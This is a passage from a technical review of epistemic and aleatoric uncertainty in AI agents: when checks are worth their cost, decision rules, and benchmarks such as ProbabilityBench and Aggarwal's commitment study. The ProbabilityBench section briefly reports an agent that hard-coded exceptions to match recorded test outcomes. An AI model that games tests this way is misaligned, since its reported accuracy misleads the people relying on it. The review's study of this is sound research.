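Expected loss can also be split into reducible and irreducible parts. In the mixed case, it is 5 before the agent learns the version and 3 or 1 afterwards, which averages 2. The difference of 3 is the value of a perfect check. The remaining 2 is irreducible and makes up 40 per cent of the total, compared with 47 per cent measured in bits and 36 per cent measured by variance.

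Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the expected fall in $h$ after unlimited new data. This fall depends on the loss function, the learning method and the data-collection policy, which plays much the same role as an acquisition class. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend instead estimating how much the next few observations can be expected to reduce $h$. For an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, this expected reduction is the value of sample information, which they trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

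Bickford Smith and colleagues also criticize mutual information as an estimate of how far uncertainty will eventually fall. In the OPEN case, where every failure probability is equally plausible, mutual information is 0.28 bits. But learning the true probability would lower the entropy by 0.86 bits if it is 0.02, and not at all if it is 0.5. The 0.28 bits is an average over the agent's own beliefs, which may be poor when it has little data. In simple models that allowed exact calculation, the researchers found that the estimate could be far from the actual reduction.

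They nevertheless found that mutual information chose better training data than total entropy did. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, though they do not claim that this holds in general. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley applied a measure of information without payoffs to experiments that aim at knowledge of the world rather than at a particular decision. An agent exploring a simulator before it has been given a task is in that position, whereas an agent about to migrate a database has a particular decision to make. The choice of measure matters there because different measures can rank the same checks differently. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, allows any non-negative, continuous, concave function of the beliefs as a measure of uncertainty,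 and each such function gives its own ordering of experiments.

### Ignorance that cannot change the choice

Two agents are deciding whether to run a script on a server, and neither knows which of two versions the server runs. The first agent thinks the script has a 0.1 probability of failing on one version and 0.4 on the other, and the second thinks these probabilities are 0.5 and 1. Both consider the two versions equally likely. The second agent has more than three times as much epistemic uncertainty (0.31 bits against 0.09), but checking the version is worth nothing to it because it would abstain on either one. A perfect check is worth 3 to the first agent, because it would run the script if the failure probability were 0.1 and abstain if it were 0.4.

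*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this point, with 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. In each task, a human or simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others, called "twins", have the same form but concern another object and leave the best plan unchanged. An agent that asks about everything it doesn't know will collect both kinds.

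To measure how much a fact matters, Tang and colleagues compute a regret:

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_1(x)\}$$

Here $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss of plan $x$ if the fact does not hold, and $\ell_1(x)$ is its loss if the fact holds. A loss of 0 means the plan is optimal, and a loss of 1 means it is impossible to carry out or does as badly as the scale allows. The regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks while the fact is unknown. It is zero when one plan is optimal either way.

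One task is to blend candy for the highest profit. With every fact known, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the records were right about the price of glucose syrup, and $5,110 if they were right about the price of maltose. Both hidden prices reduce the profit, but the glucose price doesn't change the best blend, so its regret is 0 for an agent that knows the other facts. The maltose price does change the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. An agent that asked about every fact that affected its profit prediction would ask about both prices.

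### Sequences of checks

The value of a check also depends on what else the agent knows. In a ride-scheduling task from the same benchmark, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for an agent that has only the records and 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a deadline on one vehicle, the regret is 0.353 for the first agent and 0.007 for the second.

An agent that judges checks one at a time can therefore miss a useful combination. Suppose the script fails exactly when the server's version does not match one of its settings, and all four combinations of version and setting are equally likely. Learning only the version or only the setting leaves the failure probability at 0.5, so neither check is worth anything alone. Learning both reveals whether the script will fail, which is worth 5, or 3 after subtracting 2 for running the checks.

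Repeating an unreliable check can have the same effect. In the UNKNOWN case at 0.5, one check that is right 80 per cent of the time breaks even. Suppose the agent may check again, and the errors are independent. It should abstain after an unfavourable first result, check again after a favourable one, and run the script only if both are favourable. Both are favourable with probability 0.64 on the good version and 0.04 on the bad one. The agent makes 1.5 checks on average, so the expected payoff is

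$$0.5 \times 0.64 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.04 \times 30 - 1.5 = 1.1$$

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general problem of choosing at each stage between a final action and another costly observation. Looking more than one observation ahead is especially important when there is a fixed cost. In an example from Howard, a player has to guess a coin's long-run share of heads and loses $1,000,000 times the squared error. Without further tosses, the expected loss is $2,475. Tosses cost $500 to start and $4 each. Buying 149 tosses, the best number, lowers the expected total to $2,090. Buying only one raises it to $2,954, so a player who looked just one toss ahead might wrongly decide not to buy any.

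Sometimes the main action is itself a check. Suppose $n$ databases run the same unknown version, and no query can reveal it. Running the script on the first has an expected payoff of −10, but if it succeeds, the agent can earn 10 on each of the others. The total is

$$-10 + 0.5 \times 10(n-1)$$

This is 0 for three databases and 35 for ten. In the RANDOM case, the agent learns nothing about the other databases from the first result, so it should leave all ten alone. In this example, whether the agent should take a gamble with a negative expected payoff depends only on the type of uncertainty.

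Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can act to get information. It can acquire evidence, for example by querying the version, or probe a system to see how it responds, as in a test run. It can also transform evidence it already has, for example by sorting an old log by version to reveal a pattern. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from transforming evidence, but real agents have limited computing power. James Matheson accordingly treats analysis as something to buy in a paper reprinted in Howard's collection. In one bidding problem, a company's expected profit would rise from 0.281 to 0.292 if it knew its own costs perfectly, but only to 0.285 if it analyzed them in more detail. The company should therefore pay at most 0.004 for the analysis.

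### Deciding when no check is available

If the agent has one choice to make and cannot check, an expected-payoff maximiser needs only the predictive distribution. Suppose it has several models with weights $w_k$ and failure probabilities $p_k$. Then

$$\sum_k w_k(10 - 40p_k) = 10 - 40\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the average failure probability. Disagreement among the models has no effect on the result. An ordinary dislike of losses does not change this, since an agent that counts a failure as −60 instead of −30 also needs only $\bar p$.

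The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters to a cautious agent that judges each action by its expected payoff under the worst plausible model. Suppose two equally weighted models give failure probabilities of 0 and 0.4 for running a script. The expected payoff of running it is 10 under the first model and −6 under the second. The average is 2, so a payoff maximiser runs the script, but the cautious agent uses the −6 and abstains. If both models gave a failure probability of 0.2, the expected payoff would be 2 under each, and both agents would run the script.

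Such caution is reasonable when the weights are little more than a guess and a mistake would cause a serious loss. But it can have other drawbacks, as the table shows once a perfect check is added. Regret here is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for an agent that knew the right model.

| Choice | Payoff if the first model is right | Payoff if the second is right | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
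|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −6 | 2 | −6 | 6 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Check, then decide | 9 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule favours abstaining even over checking, because checking might incur a loss of 1 and change nothing. Minimising the largest regret, the criterion behind the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, is also a cautious rule, but with the same pair of models it leads the agent to check, or to run the script if it can't check.

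The worst-case rule is also very sensitive to which models count as plausible. Adding a third model with a failure probability of 1 and a weight of one in a thousand lowers the average payoff only from 2 to 1.97, but it lowers the worst case from −6 to −30. An ensemble is a doubtful basis for such a rule because its spread can depend on how its members were initialised. Some planners use a milder rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average payoff. The original two payoffs, 10 and −6, have a standard deviation of 8, so an agent will abstain if it subtracts more than a quarter of that standard deviation from the average.

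### Side effects, delay and irreversible harm

Good's theorem assumes that a check doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the exception with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he is asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to find out. A test run on a live database can also change what it is meant to check.

The agent should count any harm the check itself might do. Suppose a query might block the database, which would lose another 30 points. In the UNKNOWN case with a failure probability of 0.5, a perfect check improves on abstaining by 4 points, so it remains worthwhile until the chance of blocking reaches 13 per cent. At 0.1, it improves on acting by only 2 points, and the limit is about 7 per cent. Delay has a similar effect. If a successful migration loses value while the agent waits for the result, the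 check remains worthwhile at 0.5 until the loss reaches 8 of the 10 points. At 0.1, the limit is 2.2 points, because the agent could already do well by acting without the check.

Liu and colleagues point out that extra observations can also expose private or sensitive data. They suggest treating privacy and safety as limits on what an agent may do, rather than weighing them against the benefit of more observations. They add that probing another agent may change the behaviour the probe was meant to reveal.

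Abstaining also has a payoff. If the old database structure contained a security hole worth −15, an agent in the RANDOM case at 0.5 should run the script, because −10 is the smaller loss.

The possibility of undoing a mistake can matter more than the probability of making one. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. They recommend judging an intervention $i$, given the history $h$, by its advantage over carrying on:

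$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h] - E[U \mid \text{continue},\, h]$$

where $U$ is the payoff. With a failure probability of 0.5, stopping the migration has an advantage of 10 if a failure costs 30. If the agent can restore a backup for a total loss of 1, running the script is worth 4.5 and stopping it has an advantage of −4.5. Running it without a check is then even better than a perfect check, which gives 4.

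At the other extreme, suppose a failure destroys data worth 1,000. The agent should not run the script unless the failure probability is below 1 per cent. A check with an accuracy $r$ is worth its cost in the UNKNOWN case at 0.5 only if

$$0.5\,[10r - 1000(1-r)] > 1$$

which requires an accuracy above 99.2 per cent. With a loss of 30, anything above 80 per cent was enough. Irreversible harm is therefore not always a reason to check: with a mediocre check, it is a reason to abstain.

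The theorem also assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusion from the result and act on it, which matters for software agents. An agent that misreads one answer in five gains no more from a perfect query than an agent that reads every answer correctly gains from a check that is right 80 per cent of the time. In the UNKNOWN case at 0.5, that gain is just enough to cover the cost of checking.

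### The split as a cheap guide

An agent may be unable to compute the value of information, because the calculation requires a payoff for every outcome, a probability for every result of every check, and a forecast of how each result would change the agent's beliefs. According to Lin and colleagues, classical theories of planning under uncertainty assume an explicit model of how the environment changes and what the agent will observe, which agents built on language models generally lack. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that an estimate of the value of information depends on how well a model can simulate data it has not seen. A model with high epistemic uncertainty may therefore misestimate how much it would learn from a check.

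Defenders of the split can reply that it gives useful advice with much less information. A short calculation supports them. The payoff of deciding after learning $q$, the true failure probability, is $\max(0,\, 10-40q)$, which equals half of $(10-40q) + |10-40q|$. The value of learning $q$ is therefore

$$\tfrac12\big(E|10-40q| - |10-40\bar p|\big) \;\leq\; 20\,E|q-\bar p| \;\leq\; 20\,\sigma_q$$

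where $\bar p$ is the mean of $q$ and $\sigma_q$ its standard deviation, the square root of the epistemic variance. If $\sigma_q$ is below 0.05, no check that only informs the agent about $q$ can be worth a cost of 1. The agent can reach this conclusion from the rough size of the stakes, without modelling any particular check.

Low epistemic uncertainty can rule out a check, but a check can be worthless even when that uncertainty is high. For the agent that thinks $q$ is 0.5 or 1, the bound is 5 but the true value is 0. The bound also requires an accurate $\sigma_q$. If the members of an ensemble share an error, $\sigma_q$ can be too small, and the agent could skip a check that it badly needs.

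The value of information can now be approximated in practice, at least when the check is a question to a user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that samples several possible questions and actions, estimates the value of each, and asks only if the best question, after subtracting a penalty for asking, beats the best action. In a question-answering test, a language model supplied the values by grading each answer against a guess at what the user meant. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared a similar calculation with confidence thresholds, which need tuning for each task. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the calculation matched or exceeded the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where the penalty for asking was high. The estimates still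 come from the model's own beliefs, so they can share its errors and omissions.

Information gain is a simpler substitute. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This will go wrong where different goals call for the same action, just as 0.31 bits about the version were worth less than 0.09. An agent can guard against that error without assigning exact values to outcomes by working out, before it checks, which action it would choose after each possible result. If the action is always the same, the check has no value for that decision.

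## Whether the estimates work when the true probabilities are known

Every rule for checking or abstaining relies on an estimate of what the agent does not know, and researchers cannot tell from an ordinary log of outcomes whether that estimate is right. A direct test requires situations where the researcher knows the true probabilities and the model does not. Several recent tests of language models come close to this, though many use questions with several right answers instead of actions with random results.

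### Scoring an estimate against the truth

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of outcomes and $p$ the model's prediction. The expected logarithmic penalty for the prediction splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the outcome. The epistemic part, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra penalty for predicting $p$ instead of $p^*$. If the prediction is 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 bits in the RANDOM case, 1 bit in the UNKNOWN case and 0.53 bits in the mixed case. These figures match those in the entropy decomposition because an agent's mutual information is the average KL divergence over all the values of $p^*$ it considers possible.

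For a single situation, though, the KL divergence measures the model's error, not its epistemic uncertainty. An agent in the OPEN case knows nothing about the script and predicts 0.5, but its error is zero if the true failure probability happens to be 0.5.

A good epistemic estimate should rank situations by the prediction's error, measured as KL divergence, however random the outcomes are. The concordance statistic measures this as the probability that, of two situations, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher error. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Even an ideal reasoner may fall short of 1. Suppose a script always fails on the version that one server in ten has and always works on the others, and the agent predicts a failure probability of 0.1 for each server. The error is 3.3 bits on the bad servers and 0.15 bits on the others, but the agent can't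 rank them correctly because it has no information about which servers are bad.

Even a striking result is hard to interpret when the true probabilities are unknown. In the study by Mucsányi and colleagues, for example, the two estimates ranked images almost identically. Knowing the true probabilities would let researchers compare each estimate with its own target.

### Questions with several right answers

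Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that common estimates work if there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose every script either always fails or always works. The error is then $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so high entropy guarantees some error. For example, a prediction with an entropy of at least 0.47 bits gives neither outcome a probability above 0.9, so its error is at least 0.15 bits.

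Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a confident prediction may be badly wrong. But if the model's average error is small, such mistakes must be rare. Suppose the average error is 0.2 bits and half of all predictions give one outcome a probability of at least 0.9. A confident mistake has an error of at least 3.3 bits, so at most $0.2/(0.5 \times 3.3)$, or 12 per cent, of the confident predictions can be mistakes. The guarantee for high entropy extends to ensembles, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction.

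These guarantees no longer hold when outcomes can be random, because a prediction of 0.5 has no error in the RANDOM case and 1 bit of error in the UNKNOWN case. Mutual information can fail too. If half of an ensemble predicts 0 and half predicts 1, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the average prediction of 0.5 may equal the true probability. Tomov and colleagues count this as a failure of the estimate. Since every member was wrong, one could equally say that the ensemble lacked knowledge and its average was right by chance.

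The theory was tested on two collections of questions with several right answers, MAQA and AmbigQA. The true distribution for each question was estimated from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer as a fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The extended collections contain 468 and 2,553 questions. TriviaQA, whose questions should each have one answer, served as the comparison. The table gives the range of concordance scores for six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

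| Estimate | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network that reads the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information among three language models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

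The ensemble of three language models had the most consistent scores on TriviaQA but was no better than guessing on MAQA. Iterative prompting also did poorly, although Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several answers. Scores fell as the true entropy rose, and on the questions with the highest entropy, many estimates tended to be higher where the model's error was smaller. This makes sense because a model that spreads its probability over many answers is closer to the true probabilities when many answers are right.

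The weak point of the experiment is its "true" distribution. Nothing about the fire triangle is random, and a model that always answers "oxygen" is always correct. But if it gives oxygen a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each, its error by this measure is about 3.1 bits. The researchers checked their distributions against two other large collections of text and found close agreement, but they concede that nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would reproduce such frequencies.

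The theory applies to actions better than the data do. If a script had three possible results with probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, a prediction of 0.98 for one of them would be a bad forecast. The theorems also imply that a simple estimate may be enough for agents that work with software when results depend almost entirely on hidden state, because high entropy is then a sign of ignorance. But the agent would have to know beforehand that the action has little real randomness, and it can't know that about a script that might have a timing fault.

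### Varying the source of uncertainty

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, test only whether an estimate can pick out wrong answers, which is less demanding. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer. A response to a vague question counts as correct only if the model asks for clarification.

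The score measures how much the average quality of a model's answers improves when it withholds the most uncertain ones. Withholding at random scores 0, and withholding in the ideal order scores 1. The table gives averages over five models, including GPT-4.1, for three of the 16 methods.

| Method | Single-answer questions | Several-answer questions | Single-answer and vague questions | All three kinds |
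|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers, grouped by meaning | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density (token probabilities combined with similarity of meaning) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every method did worse when a second source of uncertainty was present, and the two that did best on single-answer questions declined the most when several answers were acceptable. All of them still did better than chance, probably because any valid answer counts as correct here, so a model doesn't have to match a distribution. This suggests that part of the collapse Tomov and colleagues found comes from their stricter target.

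A target that accepts any of several right answers can suit questions, but it doesn't suit predictions about actions, because each run of a script has only one result. If a model predicts that the script will fail and it works, the prediction is wrong, however reasonable it was.

Results on questions with several answers also conflict. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which entropy and the consistency of responses remained robust on such questions, while stated confidence got much worse. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the valid answers together, whereas the later tests asked for one.

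Staliūnaitė and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for separation. They found that high uncertainty went with a high error rate on unambiguous questions, but that the error rate on ambiguous questions was about the same whether uncertainty was high or low. They therefore trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted their predictions using an estimate of each question's ambiguity. On standard collections, information about ambiguity improved the score for individual uncertainty measures by more than 10 points, on the same kind of 100-point scale as in the table above. Scores improved even on TriviaQA, where about 16 per cent of the questions are ambiguous.

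An agent could apply the same idea to actions. A rough label such as "this command has a known timing fault" would let it give less weight to entropy for that command and more weight to entropy for others. The label need not be an exact number of bits to be useful, but the agent needs some source for it.

### Detecting ambiguity without answers

In much of this work, "aleatoric" means that a question is vague. Nahum and colleagues argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to vagueness, for two reasons. First, a request to migrate "the customer database" could refer to either of two databases, but if the model knows nothing about either and predicts a failure probability of 0.5 for both, its answers do not vary with the meaning, so a score based on them shows no ambiguity. Second, a clear request can get a high ambiguity score if the model responds differently to two rewordings of it.

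Entropy over possible meanings distinguished ambiguous inputs from clear ones with an average score of 63.3 across three collections, including questions about pictures and requests for database queries. Methods that use answers scored 60.9, and guessing would score 50. The entropy method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens and correlated less with epistemic uncertainty. The improvement in accuracy is small, and both approaches are still weak detectors of ambiguity.

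Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, report stronger results from a model's internal activations. They had a language model rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart using the activations each question produced in four open models. The classifier's score for detecting ambiguity was on average 49 per cent higher than the scores of earlier methods. Asking for clarification when the classifier labelled a question vague raised the accuracy of the answers by an average of 9.5 per cent over the alternatives.

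But a classifier trained on originals and rewrites may learn the style of the rewrites, a concern Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise about a similar experiment by another team. They used the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect ambiguity in AmbigQA, whose questions come from real users, and got scores of 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", the scores were 0.49 and 0.60. A signal that detects vague wording therefore may not detect other sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

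None of these three experiments involves a random outcome. They support asking the user when a request is unclear, but they do not help with the RANDOM and UNKNOWN cases, where the request is equally clear in both. The first step of Nahum and colleagues' method may carry over, since an agent can list the possible states of a server as it would list the possible meanings of a request. The agent also needs a prediction for each state, which their method does not require.

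### Disagreement among different language models

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks certain. The workshop paper *Uncovering Confident Failures* addresses this by comparing several language models of similar size. It defines a model's epistemic uncertainty as the difference between how similar its responses are to one another and how similar they are to other models' responses.

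This is a version of the variance split. Suppose two models predict failure with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two responses have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The gap then works out as

$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

which is four times the epistemic variance. It is 0 if both models predict 0.5, and 1 if one always predicts failure and the other always predicts success.

Adding this gap to the variation within a single model predicted wrong answers better than the variation alone and led to better decisions about when to abstain. The gap was especially good at detecting confident errors on tasks with nearly unique answers. This agrees with the scores of 0.85 to 0.87 that Tomov and colleagues found for three models on TriviaQA. Models from different developers may also be less prone to the collapse in Young's experiment, where similar networks came to agree even though the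 epistemic uncertainty remained.

The evidence supports measuring disagreement between models, but it gives weaker support for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because the score that improved is the sum of the two. Someone who only wanted a better estimate of total uncertainty would have the same reason to use several models.

### Forecasts with exact probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about invented worlds, so the true probabilities don't have to be estimated. In one world, a committee decides whether to accept a scientific paper. The paper gets a score based on eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity, and the committee accepts it if the score plus a random adjustment reaches a threshold and the paper has no serious flaw. The model reads a short memo that leaves out some of the qualities. Because the researchers wrote all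 the rules, they can calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo. Another world concerns companies that may default on their debts.

This design includes both cases that an agent needs to tell apart, and the researchers can vary each separately. A quality left out of the memo is like the unknown database version, and the random adjustment is like the timing fault. When the memo leaves out novelty and there is no random adjustment, even the best possible forecaster would wrongly predict 7.5 per cent of decisions. When the memo includes every quality and the chance of an adjustment is doubled, that forecaster would get 6.7 per cent wrong. The two error rates are similar, but asking about novelty would help only in the first setting.

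The published figures also give an exact split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for an agent that can ask about one missing fact. The remaining entropy is the average uncertainty of someone who knows the rules perfectly.

| World | Missing fact | Entropy without it | Entropy with it | Reduction from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Novelty | 0.280 bits | 0.165 bits | 0.115 bits |
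| Credit risk | Cash buffer | 0.305 bits | 0.132 bits | 0.173 bits |

Dai and colleagues showed each of 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes, asked for a single probability, and measured its KL divergence from the true probability. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average error on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds. These errors exclude the randomness in outcomes and measure what the models had failed to learn. The study did not ask the models to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it does not show whether a model could estimate the size of its own error.

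In a separate comparison on peer review, increasing the number of examples from 0 to 50 reduced the average error of Jev, a model built to return probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. A forecaster who ignored the memo and always gave the overall acceptance rate of 24 per cent would have an error of about 0.36. Luna did worse than this with 50 examples, although its results varied a good deal between trials. It may have treated chance results in the examples as evidence of rules.

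In a third world, a model learned the rule but missed the randomness. A program may or may not have hidden a secret letter in a file name, at a position that depends on the type of report. If the letter at that position matches the secret, the probability that the program hid it there is 26/27, or 0.963, because a random letter would match 1 time in 26 even if the program had hidden nothing. From 50 examples, an agent built on Luna wrote code that found the right position and made the best possible decision in all 500 test cases. But the code gave every match a probability of 1. The agent's instructions rewarded accuracy, so it had no reason to allow for coincidences, and an accuracy score could not have revealed the omission.

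Other agents had access to the recorded test outcomes. One wrote code that listed eleven file names with accidental matches as exceptions, and so got every recorded outcome right. Because it had memorised chance events as facts, its expected accuracy against the true probabilities was 96.2 per cent, below the 98.2 per cent that the simple rule would achieve. A world model could make the same mistake with a log of past runs, and would score higher for it when tested on that log.

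Dai and colleagues also tested repeated outcomes, using Ahdritz and colleagues' procedure. With few outcomes per memo, the observed rates fitted their own target well but remained far from the distribution of true probabilities. After two runs in the RANDOM case, for example, about half of the servers have an observed failure rate of 0 or 1, although the true probability is 0.5 for every server. More runs narrowed the gap. An agent with only two runs per server should therefore rely on their covariance rather than the raw failure rates.

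### Coins, dice and simulators

Games of chance have known probabilities, so testing on them doesn't require an invented world. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", five times each. They then repeated the prompts with a word such as "fair" added. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer and the entropy over the possible answers.

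Both models answered "heads" for a fair coin and "4" for a fair die all ten times. For the coin, GPT-4.1 gave its answer a probability of 0.999, with an entropy of 0.008 bits instead of the true 1 bit. For the die, the entropy was 0.447 bits instead of 2.58. The answers were always possible results, but the probabilities didn't match the true ones in any of the ten scenarios.

These prompts ask the model to make a draw, not to forecast one, and a model that always says "heads" may well give the correct probability of one half if asked for it. Sampling from such a model could still mislead an agent. If an agent sampled a hundred predicted results from a language world model with this habit, it could get a hundred failures and conclude that the script was certain to fail. Its aleatoric and epistemic estimates would both be close to zero, even if the outcome were as random as a coin toss. Toney-Wails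 and Wails also cite a test closer to forecasting, in which Lovering and colleagues described a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles and examined the probabilities that several families of models gave to each colour. Those probabilities did not match the proportions in the bag either, and they depended on the wording of the prompt.

Simulators are closer still to an agent's task, and a researcher can read the true transition probabilities from the code or estimate them by repeating an action from a saved state. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for agents in random environments, proposes measuring aleatoric error as the absolute difference between the true variance of the next state and the variance the world model predicts. For a predicted probability of 0.5, the error is 0 in the RANDOM case and 0.25 in the UNKNOWN case, where the server's true variance is 0. *STORI* adds that a world model's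 uncertainty includes variance from states it cannot tell apart, so a researcher has to decide whether the true variance refers to the full state or only to what the agent can observe.

Some world models would fail such a test by design. *One Life to Learn* (2025), which infers the rules of a simulated world with random events, includes an agent called WorldCoder among its comparisons. WorldCoder assumes that the environment is deterministic and has a language model write a Python program to predict the next state. Such a program cannot represent a fair coin flip or doubt about a rule, so any uncertainty estimate has to come from outside it, for example from several programs that fit the same records.

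## Whether language-model agents act on the distinction

An agent could estimate its ignorance well and still not use that estimate when choosing what to do. Experiments therefore need to test whether agents choose differently when their uncertainty is irreducible, and whether separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty improves their choices. The second test requires comparing separate estimates with a single overall estimate while keeping everything else the same, as Depeweg and colleagues did when selecting training data. Tests of language-model agents rarely make this comparison.

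### Questions that nobody can answer

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, a preprint by the independent researcher Pranav Aggarwal, tests how agents respond to irreducible uncertainty. Twelve models advised a client on questions such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. A model could give a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline and tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Price direction over so short a period is close to a coin toss, and Aggarwal balanced the 40 cases so that half turned out each way. All the dates fell after the models' training data ended, so no model could have remembered the result. Aggarwal counts any decision to answer as a commitment.

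| What the model sees besides the question | Responses that commit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel that belongs to a different asset | 3.5% |

The models therefore became much more willing to answer as the evidence looked more professional, unless it was plainly about something else.

In another experiment, with 24 events, Aggarwal replaced figures with the same asset's figures from an earlier date. The models committed 24.5 per cent of the time with a short panel of real data and 37.6 per cent with a full panel of real data. The rate was 38.3 per cent when the six technical indicators were false and 36.8 per cent when every figure was false. The similarity of the last three rates shows that the models were not picking up a real signal that the researcher had overlooked. It does not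 show that the models made a mistake, because none of them could have detected the substitution.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how seven of the twelve responded to another set of unpredictable questions, about cryptocurrency, sport and rain, when they had a full panel.

| Model | Answered | Declined | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
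| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 1.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 26.4% | 37.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.6% | 76.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Searching is also an error here because, according to the instructions, a search cannot return anything about future events. Even a single model behaves differently depending on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed in this test, but it committed for 45.8 per cent of the full panels in the experiment with false figures. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect in that experiment.

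The models could read the panels. They answered almost every question that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, and nearly all of their answers were correct. None of the twelve models declined any of these questions.

Aggarwal's definition of commitment makes the main result look more alarming than it is. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50 per cent counted as commitments, the rate with the full panel would be 7.5 per cent instead of 54.0. Most of the forecasts were therefore between 35 and 65 per cent, which is not far from right for a coin toss. The instructions gave no payoffs, so it is not obvious that declining is better than saying "about 50 per cent". The forecasts did slightly worse than that, with an average squared error of 0.281, compared with 0.250 for a forecast of 50 per cent every time. This is weaker evidence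 than 257 independent forecasts would be, because the models agreed with one another 90 per cent of the time within a case.

Aggarwal also acknowledges that the weather questions are the weakest, since their panel includes a real forecast of rain and a model that repeats it may be right. Another acknowledged limit is that, in the set about cryptocurrency, sport and rain, every unpredictable question contains the word "will" and none of the answerable ones does, so a model could separate the two groups by that word alone. This can't explain why commitment rises with the panel, because the wording of the question stays the same.

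For the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, the more serious gap is that no search could have settled any question in the experiment. The models only had to tell what the panel showed from what nobody could know, so the experiment didn't test whether they could tell what nobody could know from what they could look up. An agent has to do this to tell RANDOM cases from UNKNOWN ones.

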